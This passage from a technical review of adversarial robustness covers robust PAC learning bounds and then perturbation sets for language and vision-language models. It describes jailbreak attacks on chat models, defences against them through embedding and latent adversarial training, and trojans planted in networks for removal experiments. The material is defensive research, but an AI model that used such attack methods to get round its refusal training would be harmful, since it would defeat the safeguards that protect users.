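The account of Srinivas and colleagues extends furthest beyond norm balls, because it depends only on which directions the training suppresses. A ball in a perceptual distance still contains many changes that lead off the image manifold, so training on it should also produce recognisable gradients. Rotations, shifts and changes of lighting turn one plausible photograph into another, so they move an image roughly along the manifold. Training against them alone does not suppress the network's response to static.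 If the account is right, a network trained only on the worst of several rotations of each image should resist rotations but still have gradients that look like noise, which would be quick to test on such a network.

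## Learning theory for arbitrary perturbation sets, 2019 to 2026

Explanations of why robust models learn recognisable features mostly assume a norm ball. Learning theorists have also studied arbitrary perturbation sets, which could be norm balls, ranges of rotations, or all images that people would label the same way. They mainly ask how many training examples a learner needs. If richer sets always required vastly more data, the proposed alternatives to norm balls would have little practical use. In 2019, the best general bound grew exponentially with the complexity of the class of classifiers. Two papers from 2026 reduce the bound to within a constant factor of the number of examples needed without perturbations.

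### Robust PAC learning

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is the standard framework for such questions. The learner receives m labelled examples, drawn independently from an unknown distribution, and knows a class H of possible classifiers, such as all networks with a given architecture. Each classifier answers +1 or −1. For every input x, the set U(x) contains the inputs that an attacker may put in its place. The robust error of a classifier h is

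R(h) = probability that h(z) ≠ y for at least one z in U(x)

where (x, y) is a new example from the same distribution. The learner succeeds if it returns a classifier ĥ with

R(ĥ) ≤ (lowest robust error in H) + ε

and it may fail with probability at most δ. Here ε is a margin of error rather than a radius, and δ is a probability rather than a change to an image. The guarantee must hold for every distribution.

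In the realisable case, at least one classifier in H has no robust error. The agnostic case drops this assumption, which can fail, for instance, when the perturbation sets of two images with different labels overlap. On the 8 by 8 grid, the blocky 0 and the 8 made from it are 1.7 apart, so ℓ2 balls of radius 0.9 around them share some images. Any label a classifier gives a shared image is wrong for the 0, the 8 or both.

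A proper learner must return a member of H, while an improper learner may return any classifier, such as a majority vote among several members of H. Adversarial training of a single network is proper. Its idealised form is robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM), which returns a classifier in H with the fewest robust errors on the training examples.

Theorists measure the complexity of H by its VC dimension d, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. Classifiers that divide a plane with a straight line can label three points in all eight ways but cannot do the same for any four points, so their VC dimension is 3. In the realisable case without perturbations, the best possible learners need on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples.

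### Distributions on which robustness needs more data

Robust learning can require many more examples than ordinary learning for some distributions. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies inputs x made of D numbers, with a label y of 1 or −1. Each input is drawn from a normal distribution with mean yθ and standard deviation σ, where θ is a vector of length about √D that the learner does not know. If σ is at most a small multiple of D^(1/4), one example (x, y) is enough for 99% accuracy. The learner sets w = yx and classifies each new input by the sign of its dot product with w. Against an attacker who can change every number by up to r, any learner needs at least on the order of r²√D/log D examples. For small r, a constant times r²√D examples is enough if the learner sets w to the average of yx.

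Suppose D = 150,528, as for an ImageNet photograph, σ = 12.9, and the entries of θ follow a standard normal distribution. A single example then gives about 99% accuracy without an attack. If the attacker can change each number by 0.4, which is 3% of its standard deviation, Schmidt and colleagues' formula implies that any learner with one example will misclassify, on average, at least 48% of attacked inputs. Averaging about 32 examples raises robust accuracy to roughly 99%.

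Without an attacker, one example is enough because every coordinate carries a little information about θ, and the learner can combine it across coordinates. But an attacker can compute the best estimate of θ from that example, and this estimate is small in every coordinate. Subtracting it from the inputs of one class and adding it to those of the other makes the two classes indistinguishable given the training data. The perturbation depends only on the training data, so it works against every learning method.

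On a similar distribution, a classifier can become robust without the extra examples. Schmidt and colleagues let each of the D numbers be either +1 or −1, slightly more likely to match the class than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds every number to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar rounding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of digits it needed for robustness. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

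Schmidt and colleagues also trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10. It fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but had only 47% robust accuracy on test images, compared with about 87% accuracy on unaltered test images. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers with more than 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy stopped improving after far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) studied the same two kinds of distribution in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models*. They proved that more data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models in error on unaltered inputs, and worked out when that gap eventually starts to narrow.

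Some of the extra data needed for robust training can be unlabelled. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into ordinary error and instability, which is how often a perturbation changes the model's answer. Developers can measure and reduce instability on unlabelled images, but this does not test whether the perturbations preserve the correct label, so unlabelled data cannot correct a badly chosen perturbation set.

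### A class that no proper learner can learn

Without perturbations, a finite VC dimension guarantees that a proper learner can succeed. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that this guarantee does not extend to robust learning by constructing a class of VC dimension 1 on which every proper learner fails, however many examples it receives, even in the realisable case.

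The construction starts with 3m inputs whose perturbation sets do not overlap. The class contains one classifier for every possible choice of m "weak" inputs. Each classifier outputs +1 everywhere except at one point in the perturbation set of each of its weak inputs, where it outputs −1. No two classifiers output −1 at the same point. If the correct label is +1 for all 3m inputs, each classifier is robust on 2m of them and fails on its m weak ones.

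The VC dimension is 1 because no two points can receive all four combinations of labels. One classifier would have to answer −1 at both points and another at only the first, but no two classifiers in the class share a −1 point. Yet the class's robust errors can vary widely, because its classifiers can fail on any m of the 3m inputs.

Suppose the examples come from only 2m of the inputs, all labelled +1. Exactly one classifier is robust on all of them. A learner that sees m different examples can rule out the classifiers that fail on those, which leaves 2m inputs it has not seen. Half of these belong to the distribution, but the learner can't tell which half. Any classifier it returns fails on m inputs, and on average at least half of those belong to the distribution, so the expected robust error is at least (m/2)/(2m) = 25%. Montasser and colleagues combined such classes for every m into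 a single infinite class, for which no number of examples is enough.

An improper learner can solve the finite version by always outputting +1. A majority vote among any three different classifiers in the class also always outputs +1, because at most one of them outputs −1 at any point.

This class is artificial. Montasser and colleagues left open whether any class of neural networks of practical interest has the same problem.

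### The improper learner of 2019

The same paper showed that an improper learner can succeed with any class of finite VC dimension and any perturbation set. The learner runs RERM on every subset of the training examples of a size proportional to d. It then combines the classifiers by boosting, which adds them one at a time and gives more weight to the points that earlier ones got wrong. The final vote is correct on every perturbation of every training example.

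Up to logarithmic factors, this learner needs on the order of d × d*/ε examples. The dual VC dimension, d*, swaps the roles of points and classifiers: it is the largest number of classifiers for which every possible combination of labels occurs at some point. For linear classifiers d* is about as large as d, but for some classes it is 2^(d+1) − 1. With d = 10, that is 2,047, so the bound on the number of examples could be about two thousand times higher than for ordinary learning. The learner is also computationally infeasible, because it runs RERM on the order of m^d times, which is 10³⁰ for m = 1,000 examples and d = 10.

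### The same number of examples as ordinary learning

*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) removed the exponential dependence on d. In the realisable case, their learners need on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples for every perturbation set. No smaller bound can hold for all sets, because ordinary learning, where U(x) contains only x, already requires this many. In the agnostic case, Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound is on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε², which also matches ordinary learning, while Montasser's is higher by logarithmic factors.

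Both papers are preprints, from August and September 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check them. Hanneke and Shaeiri state that they obtained their results independently of Montasser's. The two papers prove the realisable result in different ways, which makes an error in the result itself less likely.

Both methods are forms of bagging, which trains many classifiers on random parts of the training data and lets them vote. Montasser explains why this helps by comparing two averages over examples (x, y), where ĥ is the classifier that RERM finds on a random training set:

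- average of P(ĥ is wrong at some z in U(x))
- average of [max over z in U(x) of P(ĥ is wrong at z)]

The top quantity is the expected robust error of a single classifier, which can stay large however many examples there are. The bottom quantity falls roughly in proportion to d/m. A classifier from RERM may be wrong somewhere in many perturbation sets, but classifiers trained on different training sets make errors at different points, so most of them are usually right at any given point.

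### Binomial bagging and its proof

Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, binomial bagging, uses the labels 0 and 1 and has three steps.

1. For every subset A of the m training examples, including the empty one, run RERM on A and call the result h_A.
2. For a new input x, compute the share of the 2^m classifiers that answer 1.
3. Answer 1 if this share is at least one half, and 0 otherwise.

Choosing a subset at random is the same as keeping each example with probability one half, so the size of the subset follows a binomial distribution.

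Hanneke and Shaeiri bound the robust error by leaving out each training example in turn, running binomial bagging on the others, and checking whether the vote is robust on the example left out. They prove that at most 60d of the m examples fail this check. Since an example left out of training is no different from a new one, the expected robust error after training on m − 1 examples is at most 60d/m. With d = 10 and m = 60,000, the bound is 1%.

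The proof of the 60d bound uses only counting. Let q be the number of examples that fail. Each of these examples has a point zᵢ in U(xᵢ) where the vote without example i is wrong. Any classifier trained on a subset that includes example i is correct at zᵢ, because in the realisable case RERM makes no robust errors on its training examples.

**Many subsets lead to many errors.** Half of all subsets omit example i, and at least half of the classifiers trained on these are wrong at zᵢ. So at least a quarter of all 2^m classifiers are wrong there. This holds for each of the q points, so the average classifier is wrong on at least q/4 of them. No classifier can be wrong on more than q. If g is the share of classifiers that are wrong on at least q/5 points, then

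q/4 ≤ g × q + (1 − g) × q/5

which gives g ≥ 1/16.

**One pattern of errors cannot occur often.** Let M be the number of different patterns of right and wrong answers that classifiers in H can produce on the q points. At least 2^m/16 subsets lead to a pattern with q/5 or more errors, so at least one such pattern comes from 2^m/(16M) or more subsets. But a subset can lead to an error at zᵢ only if it omits example i. All the subsets behind this pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets do so. Comparing the two counts gives

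2^(q/5) ≤ 16M

By Sauer's lemma, a VC dimension of d limits M to at most (eq/d)^d when q is at least d, where e ≈ 2.718. For a fixed d, this bound grows much more slowly than 2^(q/5). With d = 1 and q = 60, the left side of the inequality is 2^12 = 4,096 and the right side is at most 16 × 163 ≈ 2,610, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction occurs for every d when q is greater than 60d, so q is at most 60d.

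This argument hardly depends on the perturbation set, because the proof takes one point from each U(xᵢ) and never uses the set's size or shape.

To get a guarantee that fails with probability at most δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri run the procedure on the first t examples, for every t from about m/4 to m − 1, and take a vote among the results. In the agnostic case, RERM may make errors on its own training examples, and a fixed threshold of one half is too crude, so they keep the average answers and use separate examples to choose the threshold.

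### How many classifiers the vote needs

Voting over random subsets approximates the full vote well and avoids running RERM on every subset, which is infeasible because even 50 examples have about 10¹⁵ subsets. Montasser's method runs RERM on the order of d* + log(1/δ) times. For each run, it chooses a random t between m/4 and m − 1 and draws t examples with replacement from the first t. The runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel, unlike the rounds of the 2019 boosting method.

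The dual VC dimension, d*, therefore no longer affects the number of examples, only the amount of computation. Montasser proved that this effect on computation is unavoidable for learners that access the class only through RERM. For every d, there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which a learner that runs RERM fewer than d* times has robust error above 20% with probability at least one third, no matter how many examples it has. In ordinary learning, a vote among three classifiers can be enough.

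The case d = 1, where d* = 3, shows the main idea. The class contains a large number of classifiers f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Each point has a sign, +1 or −1, and a list of at most one classifier. Every classifier answers with the point's sign, except that a classifier on the list answers with the opposite sign. Suppose a learner has run RERM twice and received f₁ and f₂. Consider these two points:

| Point | f₁ | f₂ | All other classifiers |
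|---|---|---|---|
| Sign +1, list contains f₁ | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Sign −1, list contains f₂ | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Neither f₁ nor f₂ distinguishes the two points, but every other classifier does, including the robustly correct one. The construction makes the class so large that two runs are unlikely to find this classifier. It also shuffles the names of the points at random, so the learner can't infer their signs from the names and can only guess, however it combines f₁ and f₂.

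A single run of RERM is enough for some perturbation sets. If each U(x) has at most k members, earlier work that Montasser cites bounds the number of examples by d log(k)/ε, up to further logarithmic factors. The grid of 775 rotations and shifts that researchers used to attack image classifiers is such a set. The natural logarithm of 775 is less than 7, so proper learning on that grid needs only moderately more data than ordinary learning. The general method removes the log k factor but returns a vote among several classifiers instead of a single classifier.

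### Why robust learning can still need more data

The 2026 results are consistent with the proof by Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning, because the 2026 bounds are for the worst possible distribution. Linear classifiers on 150,528 numbers have a VC dimension of about 150,528, so guaranteeing 1% error on every distribution takes on the order of 15 million examples, with or without an attacker. In the worked example with the normal distribution, ordinary learning took one example and robust learning about 32. Both numbers are far below the worst case, so robustness can require many more examples on one distribution without raising the maximum over all distributions.

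The new bounds are also consistent with robust overfitting in adversarial training, where robust accuracy on test images often starts to fall while robust loss on the training images is still improving. The bounds apply to a vote among classifiers that minimise robust error exactly, whereas developers usually train a single network with an approximate attack. In the 2019 construction, a single classifier can fail even if it makes no robust errors on the training data.

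The bound is also too loose to be useful for such networks. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and two classes, 60d/m is below 50% only if the VC dimension d is less than about 417, and networks with millions of weights usually have a far larger one.

Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether a vote among adversarially trained networks, each trained on a random half of the data, would reduce robust overfitting. The test should compare the vote with a single network trained with the same total computation, since each network in the vote requires its own full run of adversarial training.

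### Sets the learner does not know

RERM requires a full description of U, which nobody has for "all changes that people ignore". In 2021, Montasser and colleagues asked what a learner could do without one. In their main model, the learner submits a classifier and a labelled example to a perfect attack oracle, which either confirms that the classifier is robust on that example or returns a perturbation that fools it. PGD plays this role in adversarial training, but it can miss perturbations that fool the classifier.

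With such an oracle, a class is robustly learnable exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner when points arrive one at a time and the learner sees the correct label after each guess. It can be much larger than the VC dimension. For example, classifiers that answer +1 for all numbers above a cut-off and −1 for the rest have VC dimension 1. If there are 1,024 possible cut-offs, an adversary can force 10 mistakes by always asking about the middle of the remaining range. If the cut-off can be any real number, the adversary can keep forcing mistakes forever.

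One simple method cycles through the training examples and queries the oracle on each. Whenever the oracle returns a perturbation, the method passes it to an online learner, which handles points one at a time. The learner misclassifies each of these perturbations, so the Littlestone dimension limits how many the oracle can return. The number of training examples needed is also roughly proportional to this dimension. More complex methods need fewer examples but query the oracle more often.

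If the attack is imperfect, Montasser and colleagues can guarantee low error only against that same attack, and only as long as the attacker does not adapt. They also considered a learner that updates its classifier after each successful attack by a live opponent, and bounded the total number of successful attacks. Dai and colleagues later proposed a similar form of continual adaptation.

Ashkezari (2026), in *Robust Online Learning*, dropped the assumption that the original examples come from a fixed distribution. In each round, the learner sees a perturbed input z and guesses its label. The adversary then reveals an original x whose perturbation set U(x) contains z, along with its label. In the realisable case, the smallest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee equals the greatest depth of a tree built as follows. Each node contains two originals whose perturbation sets overlap, so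 a single z could have come from either. One branch labels one of them 0, and the other branch labels the other 1. For every path, some classifier in H must be robustly correct on all the labelled originals along it. Without perturbations, this depth is the Littlestone dimension.

Ashkezari also studied a learner that knows only that U is one of finitely many candidates. The bounds grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so they rise only modestly when the number goes from a hundred to a thousand. This could suit a developer who is unsure which of several sets best matches human judgement. However, the learner is told the original input and its label after every round, and a deployed image classifier rarely gets such feedback.

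### Tolerant and probabilistic robustness

Before 2026, one way to avoid the exponential bound was to make the comparison easier. In tolerant learning, the attacker uses the set U, but the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best classifier under a larger set V. For instance, U could be a ball of radius r and V a ball of radius (1 + α)r. According to Montasser, the best earlier bound was, up to further logarithmic factors, on the order of

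[d × (log d + p × log(1 + 1/α)) + log(1/δ)]/ε

where p is the number of values in the input. With 3,072 pixel values and α = 0.1, the term with p is about 7,400. The 2026 bounds remove this factor and the need for tolerance, since a classifier that does nearly as well as the best one under U also does so under V.

Hanneke and Shaeiri cite a 2025 proof that, even with tolerance, fully proper learning is impossible for some classes of VC dimension 1. They also give a proper learner for classes in which a single classifier can reproduce a vote wherever the vote is sufficiently one-sided. The number of examples the learner needs depends on how one-sided the vote has to be.

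Other relaxations lie between average-case and worst-case robustness. One is probabilistic robustness, under which a classifier fails on an example only if it is wrong on more than a share ρ of perturbations drawn at random from U(x). This could reduce the harm from a few bad members of a learned set. For example, if one in a thousand of a generator's input values makes it erase the object, a classifier with ρ = 1% can change its answer on those images without penalty.

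The same allowance can hide the original problem, though. For the linear classifier with 3,072 small weights, the worst change in the ℓ∞ ball flips the label, but a flip requires about 29 times the shift that a change with random signs typically causes. Almost no random perturbations flip the label, so the classifier passes the probabilistic test at any practical value of ρ. Passing also doesn't require removing the thousands of small contributions that make the classifier vulnerable.

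### What the theory leaves out

The 2026 guarantees hold for every U, including unreasonable choices, such as a set that allows the stroke that turns a 0 into an 8. In 2019, Montasser and colleagues used an extreme case, in which U(x) contains every possible input, to show that a finite VC dimension is not necessary for robust learning. The best classifier in this case assigns the same label to every input. In the realisable case, a single example is enough to identify that label, so learning is very easy even though the resulting classifier is useless.

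The theory also treats classifiers with the same robust error as equally good, whatever features they use. In Tramèr and colleagues' artificial task, a robust classifier can rely on a feature people ignore, and even infinitely many examples from the same dataset would not reveal this. Examples from a broader distribution could reveal it, but PAC learning assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution.

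Bagging raises a further difficulty for the 2019 proposal to use robustness as a prior on features. The proposal concerns the representation R(x) of a single network, but a bagged classifier has one for each member. The vote can be robust even if every member misclassifies some point in most perturbation sets, as long as the members err at different points. The members could therefore rely on features that an attacker can reverse and that people do not see. Researchers could study whether voting networks behave this way by inverting each member's representation separately.

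## Perturbation sets for language and vision-language models, 2022 to 2026

The theory of robust learning applies to any perturbation set, including a set of sentences, but text has no default set like the norm ball for images, so researchers have to define one. A language model processes a sentence as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Tokens are discrete, so the smallest possible change adds, removes or replaces a whole token.

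Changing "safe" to "unsafe" reverses the meaning of "The tablets are safe in pregnancy", while the paraphrase "Expectant mothers can take this medicine without harm" keeps the meaning without sharing a word with the original. If distance is the number of changed words, any ball around the original that includes this paraphrase also includes the reversal. Distance on the pixel grid had the same problem, since shifted stripes were further from the original stripes than a 0 was from an 8.

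### Rewrites that keep the meaning

One common set contains all sentences made by swapping words for synonyms. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and tested this set on them. They defined a word's synonyms as its nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Their main training method, SAFER, swaps words for random synonyms throughout training and keeps the original label.

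They then attacked the models in two ways. The synonym attack tries to change the model's answer without changing the meaning of the text. The antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite and succeeds if the model keeps its answer, which is an invariance-based error.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.01% | 36.63% | 57.48% |
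| BERT, SAFER | 83.81% | 10.61% | 63.33% |
| BERT, A2T | 84.44% | 21.67% | 56.51% |
| BERT, balanced | 84.66% | 25.70% | 34.25% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.74% | 30.86% | 55.86% |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 86.18% | 10.00% | 67.15% |
| RoBERTa, A2T | 86.98% | 19.78% | 56.84% |
| RoBERTa, balanced | 87.44% | 27.54% | 33.02% |

SAFER made both models better at ignoring synonyms and worse at noticing antonyms, much as large norm balls did with handwritten digits. The cost is not inevitable, because A2T, a more conventional form of adversarial training, hardly changed the antonym results. The balanced method of Chen and colleagues pulls the representation of a sentence towards that of its synonym version and pushes it away from that of its antonym version. It therefore also teaches the model which changes must matter, which a perturbation set alone cannot express. (An antonym does not always change the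 right answer, so the last column is approximate.)

Synonym swaps do not always preserve the label. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to judge reviews of films and businesses as positive or negative. Nine published attacks had altered some of the reviews by replacing words. Participants correctly labelled 88.78% of the original reviews but only 71.86% of the altered ones. Their accuracy was 55.4% for two of the attacks, which is close to guessing. For four others it was over 80%, not significantly different from their accuracy on the originals. How well a set of word substitutions preserves labels therefore depends heavily on the method used to choose the words.

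More recent methods use a language model to paraphrase whole passages. Training then takes three steps:

1. A language model writes several paraphrases of each training text.
2. A filter removes those that change the meaning.
3. The classifier trains on the remaining paraphrases with the original label, or learns to give them all the same score.

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) applies this to guard models, which estimate whether a chatbot's reply is safe, and uses another language model as the filter. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), on detecting machine-written text, keeps paraphrases whose sentence vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 to the original's. This cut-off works like the radius of a norm ball, and choosing it was also a compromise, because lower values let through changes of meaning and higher values left too little variety.

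*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) trains on a fixed set of paraphrases rather than searching for the worst one. It requests three rewrites in each of seven styles and generates them all once, before training. This takes little compute, but the method is closer to data augmentation than to adversarial training because the rewrites do not adapt to the model's current weaknesses.

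Training on paraphrases helps mainly against paraphrases. In *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026), detectors trained on texts paraphrased once by a model stayed accurate on paraphrased test texts, and training on texts paraphrased twice added little. But *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), which tests word swaps and inserted content, found the gains from paraphrasing so weak that its combined training method leaves paraphrases out. It also found that training against token swaps did not reliably protect against inserted content.

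A perturbation can also preserve a text's meaning but change its correct label. If a language model paraphrases a person's essay, a topic classifier should ignore the change, but a detector of machine-written text arguably should not, because a machine has now chosen the words.

### Small changes to token embeddings

The first layer of a language model replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. Embeddings are continuous, so projected gradient descent works on them as it does on pixels. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used this to make chat models resist jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. For a prompt with tokens v₁ to vₙ and embeddings E(v₁) to E(vₙ), their set is

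{E(v₁) + δ₁, …, E(vₙ) + δₙ : ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every i}

Each training example consists of a harmful request, a harmful reply ŷ and a refusal y. One update runs as follows.

1. Take ten gradient steps on the changes δ to make the harmful reply more probable, keeping each δᵢ inside its ball.
2. Update the weights to lower −log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ), which makes the refusal more probable and the harmful reply less so.
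3. Train on ordinary conversations as well, without perturbations, so that the model stays useful.

The search takes 20 passes through the network per example, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, an earlier method that searches over actual tokens. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that this reduces the computation for the whole training by a factor of at least 299.

The radius ε was between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding. Two vectors of equal length are at most 10% of that length apart only if their cosine similarity is at least 0.995, so the set around a prompt probably contains no other readable prompt, and no change that reverses the meaning. However, people cannot judge a point that lies between two words. Using this set assumes only that a model's output should not change sharply when its input embeddings move slightly. Whether this helps with real text has to be tested experimentally.

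Embedding-space training made the models more robust. On the Zephyr model, an attack that uses another language model to rephrase requests succeeded 10% of the time after this training, compared with 40% after R2D2. With a variant of the method, none of the main attacks succeeded on the small Phi-3 model, though the test covered only 40 harmful requests. Fine-tuning the Gemma model without perturbations did not make it more robust, so the improvement came from the perturbations.

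But the models did not always learn what people would consider relevant. Most harmful requests in the training data had the same grammatical style. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their models and the R2D2 model refused requests in that style and accepted requests in another style, whether or not they were harmful. R2D2 refused harmless requests much more often than their models did. Style predicted the label in the training data and no perturbation in the set changed it, which is also true of the number of bright pixels in handwritten digits. Perturbations within a ball around each token's embedding cannot change a request's style, because that requires changing whole words.

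*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, April 2026) offered an explanation of why training on embeddings protects against changes to tokens. Fu and Wang studied simplified transformers that predict a number from a series of worked examples, and proved an upper bound on the error under attack that falls as the training radius grows. The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions. Differences between these factors make the protection uneven. If the matrix stretches one direction by 3 and another by 0.1, a ball of radius 1 in the embedding space covers input changes of up to 1/3 in the first direction and up to 10 in the second.

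Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty on the variance of the singular values, which improved the trade-off between robustness and usefulness in tests on six language models and six attacks. Their proof is less direct evidence about text because it assumes continuous inputs that the attacker can change gradually, and does not cover jumps from one word to another. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more practical response, a 2025 method called MixAT, which adds some attacks on actual tokens to the embedding perturbations at a similar running time.

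### Latent adversarial training

The perturbations can also act deeper in the network. In latent adversarial training, the adversary changes hidden activations. If f is the part of the network before the chosen layer and g the part after it, the objective is

min over θ of E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)]

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) argued that hidden layers represent concepts more compactly than the input does, so a small change there might trigger a failure that would be very hard to find by searching over inputs. The altered activations may not correspond to any real input, which they considered an advantage because they wanted to prepare for failures nobody had found yet. To keep the search from reaching meaningless states, they limited each activation to the range seen in the current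 batch.

They first planted trojans, hidden behaviours that a specific cue sets off, in an ImageNet network. They then fine-tuned it on clean images, perturbing either the pixels or, in the latent method, the activations just before the final pooling, and tested it with 18 attacks from a benchmark of unforeseen perturbations. They compared the methods by the area under the curve of the best trade-offs between ordinary and robust accuracy. The latent method improved this area by 68% more than pixel perturbations did. Fine-tuning with pixel perturbations made most networks less robust to the new attacks. In text classification the latent method's advantage was only about 1%, and in some language-model experiments both methods strengthened a trojan instead of removing it.

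Using this set assumes that inputs with nearby activations should get the same answer, which is true only if the network already represents the right differences. In the ImageNet experiment, only an averaging step and a linear classifier follow the perturbed layer, so apart from the limit on the range, the worst δ lowers the correct class's lead by a fixed amount. The network could resist δ by doubling its activations, which doubles the lead and leaves the effect of δ unchanged, without learning to ignore any more changes to the pixels. Casper and colleagues also tried a normalised distance, which might prevent this, and saw no clear difference in the results. The objective alone gives little reason to expect human-like features, even though the measured gain on unforeseen attacks is large.

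Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the adversary a specific goal, such as eliciting a harmful reply. They perturbed the activations at four evenly spaced layers, only at the prompt positions, with a separate ℓ2 limit for each layer. The training step is otherwise like the one for embeddings. The results below are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The last column combines embedding and latent perturbations.

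| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that rephrases requests | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attack on the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Automated search over tokens | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Training with the perturbations took nine times as much compute as plain refusal training, whereas R2D2 took about 6,558 times as much on Llama 2. Sheshadri and colleagues still found jailbreaks by hand. They also warned that their automatic grader sometimes counted failed attacks as successful.

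Later work has continued to perturb hidden states. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses latent adversarial training with a radius of 6.0 and 16 search steps, applied at the embedding layer and three later layers. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) defines the set as a neighbourhood of the hidden states. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) searches for a change to the activations that acts like a paraphrase, under a constraint intended to preserve the meaning. The method raised the model's win rate on the worst phrasing of each question by 0.5 to 4 percentage points.

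### Robust image encoders for vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures by using an image encoder to turn the picture into an embedding and a language model to produce text from it. LLaVA, a widely studied open model, uses the image encoder from CLIP, which places images and written descriptions in a shared space. Because pixels are continuous, researchers can again use the ℓ∞ ball as the perturbation set, but unlike an image classifier, the model doesn't choose from a fixed list of labels.

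An earlier method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match attacked ImageNet photographs with the names of their classes. This can distort the embeddings of everything outside those 1,000 classes. It also constrains only the direction of an embedding, while LLaVA's language model uses its length too. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, avoided both problems with a method called FARE, which needs no labels. They kept a frozen copy φ₀ of the original encoder and trained the new encoder φ with

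min over φ of E[max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²]

For each photograph x, ten steps of PGD search for the attacked version z whose embedding is furthest from the original embedding of x. The update then moves that embedding back toward the original. Two passes through ImageNet were enough, and they took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP. The new encoder approximately preserves the embeddings of unaltered images, so it can replace the old one without retraining the language model.

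Schlarmann and colleagues proved that training changes the cosine similarity between an image and any description by at most 2‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖/‖φ₀(x)‖, where φ₀(x) and φ(x) are the image's embeddings before and after training. For example, if the original embedding has length 10 and training moves it by 0.5, no similarity changes by more than 0.1.

The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5 with encoders trained at 2/255 or 4/255. The caption score, CIDEr, measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100.

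| Encoder | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attack at 4/255 | Questions, unaltered | Questions, attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

FARE preserves much more of the original performance than TeCoA does. Under attack, FARE is better on captions and slightly worse on questions. An attack at 4/255 still removes half of TeCoA's performance on questions, and more than half for every other combination of robust encoder and task.

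The improvements since then look modest. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) introduces a method called DAFT and tests it at 8/255. On average, DAFT beats FARE by 1.8 points on captions and 1.4 percentage points on questions. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) instead uses encoders made robust at large scale, and shows sensible captions for attacked photographs. Comparing scores between papers is risky, though. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), LLaVA with the original encoder scores 121.3 on captions for unaltered images and 12.9 under an attack at 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues used a different attack at the same radius and found a score of 3.1 for the same kind of model.

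FARE also departs from the 2019 proposal to use robust training as a prior. It trains a new encoder to match CLIP's existing embedding, including any entries that record patterns people do not see. If an attacker can erase such a pattern, the new encoder cannot recover it from the pixels and will tend to give it less weight. But the loss still trains the encoder to keep CLIP's features wherever possible, rather than replace them with human ones.

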